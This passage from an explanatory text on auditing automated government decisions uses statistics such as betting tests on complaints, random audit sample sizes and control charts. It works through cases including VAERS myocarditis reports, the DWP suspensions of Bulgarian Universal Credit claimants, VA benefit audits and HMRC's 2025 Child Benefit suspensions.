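Dai and colleagues first tried their tests on reports to VAERS of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Doctors now know that the vaccines raise this risk in young men. The researchers entered the reports in the order they arrived in 2021, sorted people into 29 groups by age and sex, and estimated each group's share of vaccinations from official figures. They set B at 2 and allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm.

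The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. A test that counts each group's reports and has the same guarantee against false alarms took 69 reports to flag the men and 530 to flag the boys. A looser version of the counting test flagged the men after 34 reports, on 22 February, but its guarantee is only approximate for small numbers.

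These dates are impressive, but the researchers knew in hindsight to look at myocarditis. Someone watching the database in February 2021 would have had many other illnesses to consider, although doctors' reports of individual cases might have pointed to myocarditis. Official figures also broke down vaccinations by age and by sex but not by both together, so the researchers had to multiply the two shares to estimate how many young men had received the vaccine.

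Dai and colleagues also ran a harder test, on mortgages. The Markup had found racial disparities in American loan approvals from 2019. The researchers took data on about 183,000 applicants at three large lenders and divided them into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No real complaints existed, so they simulated them in three ways. In the most helpful pattern, 90% of refused applicants with a healthy ratio complained, but only 10% of the other refused applicants did. In the least helpful, the percentages were reversed. In the intermediate pattern, everyone who was refused complained.

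The table gives the average number of reports the betting test needed before its first alarm and, in parentheses, the true relative risk of the group it flagged.

| B | Mostly healthy applicants complain | Everyone refused complains | Mostly struggling applicants complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
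| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

The groups the test flagged had a much higher risk than average, even when most complaints were misplaced. The formula did not guarantee this. In the least helpful reporting pattern, one group filed 2.7 times as many reports per harmful refusal as the average, so an alarm at B = 1.2 guaranteed a relative risk of only 1.2/2.7, or 0.44, which is no evidence of extra harm. The test did better than its guarantee because the groups that complained most were mostly those with more harmful refusals.

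In the most helpful pattern, raising B from 1.2 to 1.8 meant that the test needed about 26 times as many reports, and the groups it found were only slightly worse off. In one of the 100 trials, the test had not sounded an alarm after 40,000 reports.

The experiment supports using the test to decide where to investigate, but not who is at fault. Lenders also consider things such as credit history, so some of the "harmful" refusals may have been reasonable. The simulation also didn't account for real complainants talking to each other.

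### Twenty-nine Bulgarian constituents

In October 2021 people began contacting Kate Osamor, the MP for Edmonton in London, because the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had suspended their Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. Osamor described their cases in a debate the following January (Parallel Parliament, 2022). Her office eventually heard from 29 people with almost identical stories, all of them Bulgarian. One had gone 11 months without the benefit. The department had since restored payments to several of them, and as far as Osamor knew it had not closed any of their claims for fraud.

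When Osamor's office asked about a case, the department usually said only that its risk review team was handling it. The team had suspended about 149,000 claims since May 2020 on suspicion of fraud. A caseworker who saw only one of the 29 files would have had no reason to think about nationality. Osamor's office noticed the pattern because the same few people handled all 29.

The minister, David Rutley, replied that the team chose claims on the basis of intelligence about fraud and that nationality was not a factor. For that reason, he said, the department did not need to assess the effect on equality. The threat of fraud was real, and in 2020 the department had stopped an attack by organised criminals trying to claim £1.9 billion.

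Rutley was describing the information the department used to choose claims, but Osamor wanted to know whose claims it chose. A rule that doesn't use nationality can still select mostly Bulgarians, for instance if it selects claims with a type of document that many Bulgarians use. Such a rule might be a serious flaw, or a reasonable response to a gang that used Bulgarian identities. To find out which, the department would first have had to compare the share of Bulgarians among suspended claims with their share among all claims.

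The department asked people for their nationality when they first claimed Universal Credit, but it did not use the answers in its risk reviews. Rutley said in a written answer, *Social Security Benefits* (Parallel Parliament, 2022), that the team recorded no demographic data because it was "not relevant to the fraud risk". Another answer on Parallel Parliament shows that the benefit payment systems did not record nationality either. The department published statistics based on people's nationality when they first registered for National Insurance, but it warned that these were not a reliable guide to current nationality. They might still have been good enough to detect a disparity as large as the one Osamor suspected. In *Risky business*, an article for the British charity Child Poverty Action Group, Stevens asked how the department could check for bias if it didn't monitor the effect by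 nationality.

Chance alone cannot explain why all 29 complainants were Bulgarian. Even if one in five Universal Credit claimants in Edmonton had been Bulgarian, the probability that 29 unconnected complainants would all be Bulgarian is less than one in a billion billion. But the complainants may well have been connected. After Osamor helped a few Bulgarians, they might have told their friends, while people of other nationalities went elsewhere for help. Charities and other organisations had also told her about Romanian and Polish cases, but not British ones. Her evidence justified an investigation, but it could not show how much more often the department suspended Bulgarians' payments than anyone else's.

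A later inquiry only partly answered her question. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, examined the machine-learning model that DWP applies to requests for advance payments of Universal Credit. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) concludes that nationality is not a risk factor in that model and that EU citizens are at no greater risk of disadvantage from it. However, the IMA relied partly on classified information that outsiders can't check, and it didn't explain in its published summary why the risk review team suspended these 29 claims.

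### When complaints give the wrong picture

Word of mouth in Edmonton is a mild form of a wider problem. Suppose an advice centre opens in a town that receives 1% of the model agency's decisions. The software has no flaw there, but the centre helps so many people to appeal that the town accounts for 10% of all appeals. In the appeal data, the town looks exactly like the affected group. The test's mathematical guarantee doesn't help, because the basic form of the test assumes that reports arrive independently, and 50 letters from one advice centre are not independent.

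The agency can tell the two apart by reading some of the files. Every file from the affected group will contain the same mistake, while the town's files will contain a mixture of unrelated mistakes and correct decisions. The agency can also set aside the centre's cases and check whether the pattern persists among other people in the town. It should not dismiss complaints merely because somebody organised them. In Arkansas, the people who asked Legal Aid for help led its lawyer to real faults in the home-care software.

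Dai and colleagues leave open how people would behave once they knew reports could trigger an investigation. A campaign group would have a reason to encourage complaints even if it had found no error, and a company might encourage complaints about a competitor.

A test also can't flag a group that the records don't identify. Suppose the model agency records whether applicants are self-employed but not whether they have childcare costs, and 10% of its decisions concern self-employed people. Appeals from self-employed people would make up 18% of the total, with 50 from the affected group and about 41 from others. The over-representation falls from a factor of 10 to 1.8, and a test with B set at 2 would probably never detect it. Recording more features helps, but the agency has to think of them in advance, and some, like nationality, are sensitive.

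The annual checks in New Zealand had a second flaw besides the missing exemption. MSD had expected about a third of the people who replied to report a change in their circumstances, but about 80% did. Staff fell behind, and the system suspended payments to people whose replies had not yet been processed. The ministry could not quickly separate these people from those who had never replied, so staff read 51,000 files one at a time. At ten minutes a file, that would be about four years of work for one person. They found that the backlog had affected 2,460 people on main benefits and 11,990 on supplementary payments, with some people in both groups. If the system had recorded the date of each reply next to the date of each suspension, a simple search could have produced a first list of those affected.

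One man's case shows how the two flaws could combine. The Otago Daily Times' *Pensioner left distressed after double MSD botch-up* describes Tom Evison, 84, who handed in his documents a week before the deadline. The ministry didn't process them in time, so it stopped his disability allowance, and because the law lacked the exemption, it stopped his winter payment too. His fortnightly income fell by about $200. The warning letter had given only one reason, that he had not confirmed his circumstances. If staff had filed his complaint under that heading, it would have looked like his own mistake and hidden both flaws.

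The hardest groups to find are those that rarely complain. Rutley told Parliament that about 65% of people whose claims the risk review team suspended never got in touch, which he called "a remarkable figure". He evidently took it as a sign of fraud, and many of those claims probably were fraudulent. But Osamor's constituents often spoke English as a second language and struggled to reach the department, and others in their position may have given up. The 65% comes to about 97,000 claims. If one in twenty was genuine, the department had wrongly cut off nearly 5,000 people who never contacted it, slightly more than the number whose benefits it had by then restored.

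The formula limits how far complaining can exaggerate a group's risk, but a low share of complaints doesn't prove that the risk is low. Suppose members of the model agency's affected group were a tenth as likely to appeal, perhaps because they knew little English. They would file five of the 455 appeals, or 1.1%, while receiving 1% of the decisions. Their share of appeals would look ordinary even though all 1,000 of their decisions were wrong.

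## Auditing random samples of decisions

A random audit reaches people who never complain, because it picks files by chance. If the model agency re-examines 1,000 randomly chosen decisions, about ten will involve the affected group, whether its members file 50 appeals a year, five or none. If the agency samples grants as well as refusals, the audit will also find people who received money they were not entitled to.

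Unappealed decisions are not necessarily sounder than the rest. At the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, errors were about as common in unappealed decisions as in decisions overall, according to research cited by Ho, Marcus and Ray. Appeals can also take years, and an agency may repeat a mistake thousands of times before a court finds it.

### Running an audit

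The agency starts with a complete list of its decisions and has a computer pick from it at random. Decisions missing from the list can't be picked. *VA Disability Benefits* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the Board of Veterans' Appeals had to change its sampling to make sure it covered decisions from the end of the financial year. Those may be the worst decisions of the year if staff hurry to meet annual targets.

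A reviewer then decides each case without seeing the system's answer, to produce the reference decision. A reviewer who knows that the system refused a claim may look for reasons to agree. The reviewer also needs the original documents, not a summary prepared by the system.

Next, someone compares the two answers and records why they differ. The cause might be a mistyped figure, missing evidence, a wrong rule in the software or a question on which reasonable people disagree. Ho, Marcus and Ray advise checking the reasoning as well as the result, because a decision can be right for the wrong reasons. For example, the model agency's software fails to subtract childcare costs for every self-employed parent. Some of these parents would be over the income limit even after the subtraction, so the software is correct to refuse them, but the faulty calculation in their files is further evidence of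 the flaw.

Finally, the agency estimates its error rate. If 100 of 2,500 files are wrong, the estimate p is 4%, and the usual margin of error is:

**1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96/2,500) = 0.8 percentage points**

The true rate is therefore probably between 3.2% and 4.8%. If the agency had read only 300 files and found 12 errors, the range would have been 1.8% to 6.2%.

### How many files to read

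The right number of files depends on what the agency wants to find out. Suppose a flaw touches a share q of all decisions. The chance that one random file misses it is 1 − q, and the chance that n files all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one affected file, the agency needs:

**(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − q)**

In the model agency, q is 1%, so n is 299. Dividing 3 by q gives almost the same answer and is easier to remember.

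A single affected file might not be enough, because it will be one of about 12 wrong decisions in the sample and may look like any of the others. Three files with the same mistake are easier to notice. The chance of drawing fewer than three is the sum of the chances of drawing none, one and two:

**(1 − q)ⁿ + nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ + ½n(n − 1)q²(1 − q)ⁿ⁻²**

With 630 files, the chances of drawing none, exactly one, and exactly two are 0.2%, 1.1%, and 3.6%. These add up to 4.9%, so the agency has a 95% chance of drawing at least three.

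It takes many more files to notice the flaw from the overall error rate alone, which would have been 3% without the flaw and is 4% with it. Suppose the agency accepts a 5% risk of announcing a change when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the real one (its *power*). Those choices put the standard values 1.96 and 0.84 into the formula:

**n = [1.96√(0.03 × 0.97) + 0.84√(0.04 × 0.96)]²/(0.04 − 0.03)² ≈ 2,500**

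This assumes the agency knows the old rate was exactly 3%. If it has to estimate both years' rates from audits, it needs about 5,300 files from each year. Even then, it would learn only that errors had increased, unless it had also recorded their causes.

The table assumes two hours' work per file.

| What the agency wants | Files | Expected from the affected group | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
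| At least one affected file | 300 | 3 | 600 |
| At least three affected files | 630 | 6 | 1,260 |
| To see the error rate rise from 3% to 4% | 2,500 | 25 | 5,000 |
| To test a group it already suspects | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The audit in the last row needs far fewer files because the agency draws only from self-employed parents with childcare costs, and every decision it checks will be wrong. If the group's error rate were an ordinary 3%, an audit of five files would find five errors only about once in 40 million tries. Detecting a flaw that affected only half the group's decisions would take a slightly larger sample. With ten files, the agency would have about a 95% chance of finding at least three errors, compared with 0.3% at the ordinary rate.

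Simple random sampling is poor at detecting flaws that affect very small groups. If the flaw affected only 40 people, the agency would have to read more than 7,000 files for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of their cases.

### Choosing which groups to sample

An agency can get some of both benefits by dividing its decisions into groups, called *strata*, and drawing a separate random sample from each. Sensible groups include people covered by an exception in the law, cases that depend on a new data source, and decisions made since the last software update. The agency can also use complaints to identify other groups. The US Social Security Administration's internal appeals body selects some of its samples based on the issues and facts in the cases, but not on who decided them.

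Ho, Marcus and Ray warn that heavy sampling of one kind of case may single out people of a particular sex or ethnic group. Officials may also take more care over cases they expect auditors to read and less over the others. This risk extends to officials who approve recommendations made by software, though not to the software itself.

If an agency samples some groups more heavily, it has to weight the results. Suppose the model agency reads 100 files from self-employed parents with childcare costs and 500 from everybody else. It finds 100 errors in the first set and 15 in the second, or 115 out of 600, which looks like an error rate of 19%. But the first group receives only 1% of decisions, so the correct estimate is:

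**0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 3% = about 4%**

GAO noted in 2005 that the Board of Veterans' Appeals still did not properly weight the sampled decisions when calculating accuracy.

The 2026 audit of the VA's automated death-benefit grants used two strata because early tests had suggested that the software made more mistakes when the cause of death was hypertension. The VA Office of Inspector General drew 80 files from the 1,003 hypertension cases and 80 from the other 7,485, so each hypertension file represented about 13 decisions and each of the other files about 94. One more wrong payment in the second sample would have added roughly 90 to the estimated total, which is partly why the estimate, based on nine wrong payments, ranged widely, from 124 to 713.

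The benefits agency objected that the auditors had not explained why hypertension claims were "more prone to error". The auditors replied that they had never concluded this and had sampled those claims heavily to test whether it was true. Their published total is consistent with about five wrong payments in the hypertension sample and four in the other, which would not be a meaningful difference.

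Even without separate samples, auditors can learn a lot by breaking down their results by type of claim. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates Led to Some Burial Transportation Benefits Being Incorrectly Processed* examined 150 automated burial claims from January 2023 to March 2024. The system handled 90% of burial allowances and 95% of plot allowances correctly but mishandled an estimated 79% of claims for transporting the body. This breakdown pointed to a problem with one benefit, whereas the overall figure, 83% of claims with an error, would have suggested that the whole system was broken. For transport claims, the software lacked the necessary rules and the VA's policy was inconsistent, and the system denied some claims that it should have passed to staff. By September 2025 the VA had corrected the policy and the automation to the auditors' satisfaction.

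### Searching for groups nobody suspected

Auditors often don't know which group to examine. A computer can calculate the error rate for every recorded feature and combination of features in the audited files, then list the groups with the highest rates. Some programs save time by splitting the files on the feature that best separates right decisions from wrong ones, then splitting each part again.

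A search through many small groups will always turn up some that look bad by chance. Suppose the model agency has audited 2,500 files and recorded 40 features, each of which occurs independently in 10% of cases. These features form 780 possible pairs, and each pair will appear in about 25 files. Even if every group's true error rate were 3%, about 30 of the pairs would have three or more errors, a rate of at least 12%. An official who saw only the worst of these would think the agency had found a serious problem.

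With the Bonferroni correction for 780 comparisons, a pair needs seven errors in its 25 files to count as a finding. The affected group, with errors in all 25, is well above that threshold. A flaw that made only 12% of a group's decisions wrong would probably go unnoticed.

Alternatively, the agency can search half of the files for suspicious groups and test the most suspicious few on the other half. If it tests only five groups, it has to correct for five comparisons instead of 780. It could also draw new files from those five groups, which would take little work because each test needs so few files.

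Like the tests on complaints, a search can't pick out a group that the records don't identify. At best it might flag self-employed people in general, and an expert would have to read the files to find out what the wrongly decided cases had in common.

The Regulatory Review reports that the Social Security Administration has a tool that checks draft decisions for more than 30 types of possible error. Software like this can check every draft, but fully re-examining a random sample of files may find types of error that the software's designers didn't anticipate.

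### What random review did for veterans

For about 15 years, the Board of Veterans' Appeals ran a programme that shows how little an audit can achieve, even with a proper random sample. A computer selected 5% to 10% of judges' draft decisions for a team of full-time lawyers to read. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

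Because the drafts were selected at random, the reviewed ones were similar on average to the rest. This made the programme a natural experiment, in which ordinary administration creates the conditions of a scientific trial. If the review removed errors, veterans should have appealed the reviewed decisions less often, and the court above the Board should have *remanded* fewer of them (sent them back for another decision).

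In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) tested whether quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals reduced appeals and remands, using data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. They found no appreciable difference between reviewed and unreviewed cases. One of the researchers, David Ames, had run the Board's quality review office and had come to suspect that its work was not helping veterans.

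The Board nonetheless told Congress and the public that between 91% and 95% of its decisions were accurate. *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Ho is a fellow, reports that the court sent back nearly three-quarters of the appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as free of error. Veterans presumably appealed the decisions they had the best chance of overturning, so the figure can't be applied to all the Board's decisions. Even so, the review was supposed to predict what the court would do, and the figure suggests it often failed to.

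The researchers attribute this to the programme's conflicting purposes. It was supposed to find errors, but it also produced the accuracy rate by which others judged the Board, and every error it found lowered that rate. Reviewers applied a very lenient standard. Ho, Marcus and Ray, drawing on a 2020 companion study by Ames and colleagues, add that an agency's standard can weaken over time without any formal change.

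Arithmetic supports this explanation. If reviewers read 1,000 drafts and report 94% accuracy, they have found errors in only 60. Even if the judges correct all 60, the other 940 go out unchanged, with any faults the court will later object to, so the average remand rate can hardly change.

If judges wrote all their decisions more carefully because any draft might be selected for review, reviewed and unreviewed decisions would have improved equally, and the experiment would have missed the benefit. The high remand rate gives little sign of such an improvement, although it might have been even higher without the programme.

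A new definition of error can also change the accuracy rate, even if the decisions stay the same. In 2002 GAO criticised the Board for being too strict, because it counted mistakes in a decision's format that would never lead a court to overturn it. Without those mistakes, the accuracy rate for 2001 would have been 92%. By 2005 the Board had stopped counting errors that could not lead to a reversal or remand. The change was reasonable, but it shows why an agency should publish its definition of an error with its accuracy rate.

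GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) found that the Board of Veterans' Appeals had lost data and that auditors could not verify its accuracy rate for two of the four years they examined. Over three years, the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims sent back about 80% of the Board decisions appealed to it, often because the Board had not explained its findings adequately. Officials admitted that they had not fully analysed the causes of the most common errors and remands.

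In December 2024 the Board adopted written procedures for the calculation and renamed the result a "quality assurance rate". It also began recording whether judges agreed to correct the errors reviewers found, and most did. By March 2025 it had hired a consultant to help study the causes of errors, but GAO had not yet seen a written plan. The Board also said it had begun returning remanded cases to the judges who had signed the original decisions. Judges may learn from these cases, but someone still has to compare the remands across judges.

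Making a measure a target can also corrupt it outside the courts. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2019) describes the case of Sunnyvale, California, which President Clinton praised in 1993 as a model of performance measurement. When its overall score fell, the city changed the weights in the formula, and when that didn't help, it abandoned the score.

### When the auditors are wrong

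Reviewers make mistakes too, and their mistakes matter most when wrong decisions are rare. Suppose the model agency audits 2,500 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. The reviewers catch 90 of those but also mark 2% of the 2,400 correct decisions as wrong, which adds 48. They report 138 errors, a rate of 5.5%, and more than a third of these are false.

If the agency knows how often its reviewers make each kind of mistake, it can correct the total with the same formula that estimates a group's error rate from its appeals:

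**(5.52% − 2%)/(90% − 2%) = 4%**

To learn those rates, the agency can slip in some files whose answers a panel of experts has already agreed on. It can also have two reviewers judge some files without seeing each other's answers, to find out how often they disagree.

Experts would also disagree about some kinds of case. Ho, Marcus and Ray cite two social security judges who worked in the same office and heard claims from the same population. One granted 89% of claims and the other 19%. An auditor who thought like the first judge would count most of the second judge's refusals as errors. GAO urged the Board of Veterans' Appeals to study how consistent its judges were, but the Board refused, arguing that judges should be independent and that some variation is proper. Both arguments have merit, but a gap as large as the 70 percentage points between the two social security judges should be examined.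 For decisions like these, an audit should report disputed answers separately from clear mistakes.

A more dangerous problem is that all the auditors can agree and be wrong. If the model agency's auditors train from a manual that omits the childcare deduction for self-employed people, they will approve every refusal in the affected group and report an error rate of 3%. A larger sample won't help, because the auditors make the same mistake as the software. To guard against this, the agency can give some of the files to an outside lawyer who works from the legislation instead of the manual.

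The VA's own reviews of its automated death-benefit grants used a narrow checklist and had a similar weakness. In the period the inspector general audited, reviews prompted by software updates or known trends led to no recommendations for improving the automation, even though every file in the inspector general's sample had the same defect.

### Deciding some cases without the system

Engstrom and Ho propose another use of random selection, which they call *prospective benchmarking*. When an agency adopts an automated tool, it sets aside a random share of new cases for officials to decide without the tool. For a random set of cases, for instance, the Social Security Administration could switch off the program that checks draft decisions for errors. The agency then compares those cases with the ones decided with the tool.

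Random selection avoids the bias that can arise when offices choose whether to adopt a practice. When the Social Security Administration tried to evaluate the practice of grouping similar cases, it compared offices that had volunteered for it with offices that had refused. Offices that volunteer may have better managers, so their results could have been better even without the practice.

Suppose the model agency reserves 1,000 cases a year for officials. About ten will come from the affected group, and the officials, who know about the childcare deduction, will grant all ten. Comparing averages would not reveal the flaw, because it changes the share of claims granted by at most one percentage point, well within the variation expected from 1,000 cases. The agency can learn much more if it also runs the software on the same files without using the results. If the officials make about 50 mistakes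 and the software makes 40, the two will disagree in roughly 90 cases. Ten of those, or 11%, will concern self-employed parents with childcare costs, who make up only 1% of the files.

The agency then needs independent reference decisions for only the 90 disputed files instead of all 1,000. But it would miss any error that both the officials and the software made, so it should also re-examine some of the files they agreed on.

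Benchmarking can also test whether human sign-off works. If officials grant an application when they decide alone but wrongly refuse it when the software recommends refusal, they are deferring to the software. Engstrom and Ho add that the reserved cases help officials keep their skills and give the agency new data for updating a model as its applicants change. An agency that buys software whose code is secret can still hold the vendor to a performance standard.

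Officials can also err by overruling software that is right. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) examined a random sample of cases from April to September 2024 in which staff had overridden a warning or calculation in the disability-rating system. It estimated that about 9,900 overrides were unwarranted or lacked a proper justification. They caused only about $67,200 in improper payments and unnecessary examination costs, though the auditors warned that they could affect later payments. The review also found that weak oversight tools could send quality reviewers to cases that contained no override. The VA introduced a new reporting dashboard in February 2026.

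Engstrom and Ho consider benchmarking a small burden, since its only drawback is that some cases don't get the benefit of the new tool. For the people in those cases, that could mean a longer wait or a greater risk of human error. In the model agency, the ten affected people whose cases go to officials get the right answer, while the other 990 are refused until the agency acts on the comparison. Engstrom and Ho also doubt that agencies will benchmark voluntarily, because an agency that has promoted a new tool has little reason to look for its failures.

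## Charting decisions over time: the 2025 Child Benefit suspensions

An audit gives an error rate for the period it covers. To catch a new problem while it is still growing, an agency has to track some figure from week to week and decide how big a change deserves attention. In autumn 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, stopped Child Benefit payments to nearly 24,000 families, more than half of whom were probably entitled to them, and it counted the families' phone calls throughout that time.

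### From pilot to rollout

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose it, but HMRC may hear nothing from a family between the first claim and the child's sixteenth birthday, so it can keep paying for years after a move. The UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, describes in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) how HMRC tried to find these families in the Home Office's travel records.

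The records come mainly from passenger details that airlines and other operators send before departure, so they include people who cancelled or missed their trip. The Home Office warned HMRC that the data could not prove where somebody lived and could only be used as a reason to ask.

HMRC ran a pilot from March to December 2024. It gave the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, and the Home Office returned those who had apparently been abroad for 12 weeks or more. Experienced staff then checked these people in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax, and dropped the 12% who still seemed to have a job in the UK. HMRC opened enquiries into 3,656 of the rest and suspended their payments at once. It eventually found 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries.

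The full rollout began in August 2025 with three changes from the pilot. The experienced staff were not available, so HMRC used temporary staff. HMRC thought they lacked the judgement needed to read PAYE records, so it moved the PAYE check to the end of the process, after the suspension. In a written answer, a minister gave the reason for this move as streamlining (UK Parliament, 2025). HMRC also sent parents who had travelled to European Economic Area countries a form with 73 questions, up from 14 in the pilot.

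The third change, which nobody at HMRC chose, was that the Home Office searched the previous five years of travel instead of 12 months, so a parent could come under suspicion for an absence before the child was born. HMRC found out only after the rollout had started, because it had been monitoring the overall share of claimants who matched, and that share was about the same as in the pilot.

Without the employment check, the gaps in the travel data mattered much more. HMRC suspended payments to people who had cancelled a holiday and to people who had flown out and come home by ferry. About 800 of the claimants lived in Northern Ireland, where people commonly return through the Republic of Ireland and across the land border, leaving no record of a flight back to the UK.

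HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making. Staff following guidance decided on each of the 23,794 suspensions, but their review did not stop the flaw. In the file of a woman who had flown from Belfast and come home through Dublin, an official would have seen a flight out and no flight back. The tax records that could have cleared her were in a system the official was not supposed to check until later. In the busiest week, staff opened 5,240 enquiries.

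### Why the counts differ

HMRC's figures for how many of these people were eligible changed several times.

| Date of figures | Payments restored or claimant eligible | Ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of October 2025 | About 3,600 | Not given | Not given |
| End of December 2025 | 17,048 | 1,109 | 5,600 |
| March 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | About 500 |
| April 2026 | 14,156 (59%) | 9,010 (38%) | 628 (3%) |

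The first row comes from Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* and matches the 15% that HMRC reported to the Treasury Committee (2026), the MPs who oversee HMRC. That percentage was low because most enquiries were still open.

The December figures, reported in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026), had the opposite problem. They suggested that only 5% of claimants had been ineligible, but HMRC settled most of the ineligible cases last, in January and February, because people who have left the country seldom answer letters. HMRC also found that it had recorded some data wrongly, according to a summary of the Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). That presumably explains why the number of eligible people fell by more than 3,000 between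 December and March.

The last row is the National Audit Office's own analysis. The 628 open cases include 507 people who had asked HMRC to reconsider after it first judged them ineligible. The 14,156 eligible claimants are the 8,829 people whom HMRC confirmed as eligible plus the 5,327 whom it cleared when it brought the PAYE check back. The press release for the National Audit Office's report, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, refers to "over 8000" eligible claimants, which seems to leave out the 5,327.

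None of these counts is based on full reference decisions. From late October HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, and the restored PAYE check was looser than the pilot's, so some of the 59% may have been living abroad. HMRC also ended payments to people who never replied, and a few of them may have been in the UK and given up.

### A control chart of the calls

Walter Shewhart developed the control chart for manufacturers in the 1920s. *Bristol, Shipman, and clinical governance* (Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) explains that the chart separates two kinds of variation that call for different responses. *Common-cause* variation is the ordinary fluctuation of a stable process, and *special-cause* variation means that something has changed. Managers waste effort if they treat every ordinary fluctuation as a crisis, but a real change will continue if they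 ignore it.

HMRC expected more calls as it opened more enquiries. It handled 132 calls in the week of 15 September and 1,131 two weeks later, but the increase may have only reflected the growing number of enquiries. Dividing each week's calls by the number of active enquiries adjusts for that growth. The National Audit Office published both figures for each week.

In the first two weeks hardly anyone called, probably because the letters had only just gone out. Over the next six weeks, from 11 August, HMRC handled 621 calls. The active enquiries for those weeks add up to 9,630, counting an enquiry again for each week it stayed open. The average rate, p, is therefore 621/9,630, or 6.45%. The usual upper limit for a week with n active enquiries is:

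**p + 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)**

The square root is the standard deviation that chance alone would produce. A stable process would rise more than three standard deviations above its average only about once in 740 weeks. For the week of 29 September, which had 8,668 active enquiries, the limit is:

**6.45% + 3 × √(0.0645 × 0.9355/8,668) = 7.2%**

| Week beginning (2025) | Active enquiries | Calls | Calls per 100 enquiries | Usual limit | Widened limit |
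|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August | 871 | 85 | 9.8 | 8.9 | 15.0 |
| 18 August | 1,107 | 102 | 9.2 | 8.7 | 14.0 |
| 25 August | 1,325 | 87 | 6.6 | 8.5 | 13.4 |
| 1 September | 1,534 | 74 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 12.9 |
| 8 September | 1,755 | 141 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 12.5 |
| 15 September | 3,038 | 132 | 4.3 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| 22 September | 5,252 | 403 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 9.9 |
| 29 September | 8,668 | 1,131 | 13.0 | 7.2 | 9.2 |
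| 6 October | 12,507 | 1,486 | 11.9 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 13 October | 16,850 | 2,156 | 12.8 | 7.0 | 8.4 |

The usual limits are too tight for these data. Three of the six baseline weeks would trigger alarms. The first two are above the upper limit, and the week of 15 September is below the lower limit of 5.1%. The formula treats each enquiry as an independent yes or no, but one parent may call four times, and a batch of letters can prompt many calls at once. As with correlated errors, weak links between cases add a lot of variance.

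Excess scatter of this kind is common. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, a study of Dutch intensive care units from 2013 to 2023, had to widen its overall limits in every year. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* compared 41 hospitals and found several that looked abnormal, but only one still looked worse than expected once the analysis allowed for excess scatter.

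*Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* sets out a correction devised by David Laney, which measures the scatter instead of assuming it. First, express each week's rate as a number of standard deviations from the average. For HMRC's six weeks these are +4.0, +3.7, +0.2, −2.6, +2.7 and −4.7. The changes from one week to the next are then 0.2, 3.6, 2.8, 5.3 and 7.4, which average 3.86. Chance alone would give an average change of 1.128, so the real scatter is larger by a factor of:

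**3.86/1.128 = 3.4**

Multiplying the margin by this factor raises the limit for the week of 29 September from 7.2% to about 9.2%, still far below the actual rate of 13.0%. The six earlier weeks are now all within their limits, as is the week of 22 September, which was outside the usual limit.

### What the alarm would have been worth

HMRC could have drawn this chart on Monday 6 October. It noticed the problem around the middle of the month. *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2026), a Treasury minister's written answer, gives the same date. At that point calls were still rising, and MPs and journalists had begun to ask questions. HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October.

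HMRC opened about 14,600 of the 24,170 enquiries in the weekly figures after the week of 29 September. (The total is higher than 23,794 because it includes about 370 late enquiries without an immediate suspension.) If HMRC had stopped on 6 October, and the same 59% of those people were eligible, it would have spared more than 8,000 eligible claimants an enquiry. That is the most the chart could have achieved, because it assumes no delay. HMRC took about two weeks to stop after it noticed the problem. With the same delay after an alarm on 6 October, it would have avoided about 6,000 enquiries.

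Nobody had set up such a chart in advance, and it is easy to choose a good baseline when the outcome is known. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, set their baseline first when they tested a system for monitoring the health of newborn babies. They calculated normal rates from births in 2001 to 2004 and used them to judge births in 2005. HMRC had only six usable weeks, and Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed (2026), in *The I′-chart*, warn that control limits become less reliable with fewer than about 20 to 25 points.

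The call figures are also unaudited, and calls are only a proxy for wrongful suspensions because a confusing letter would lead both eligible and ineligible people to call.

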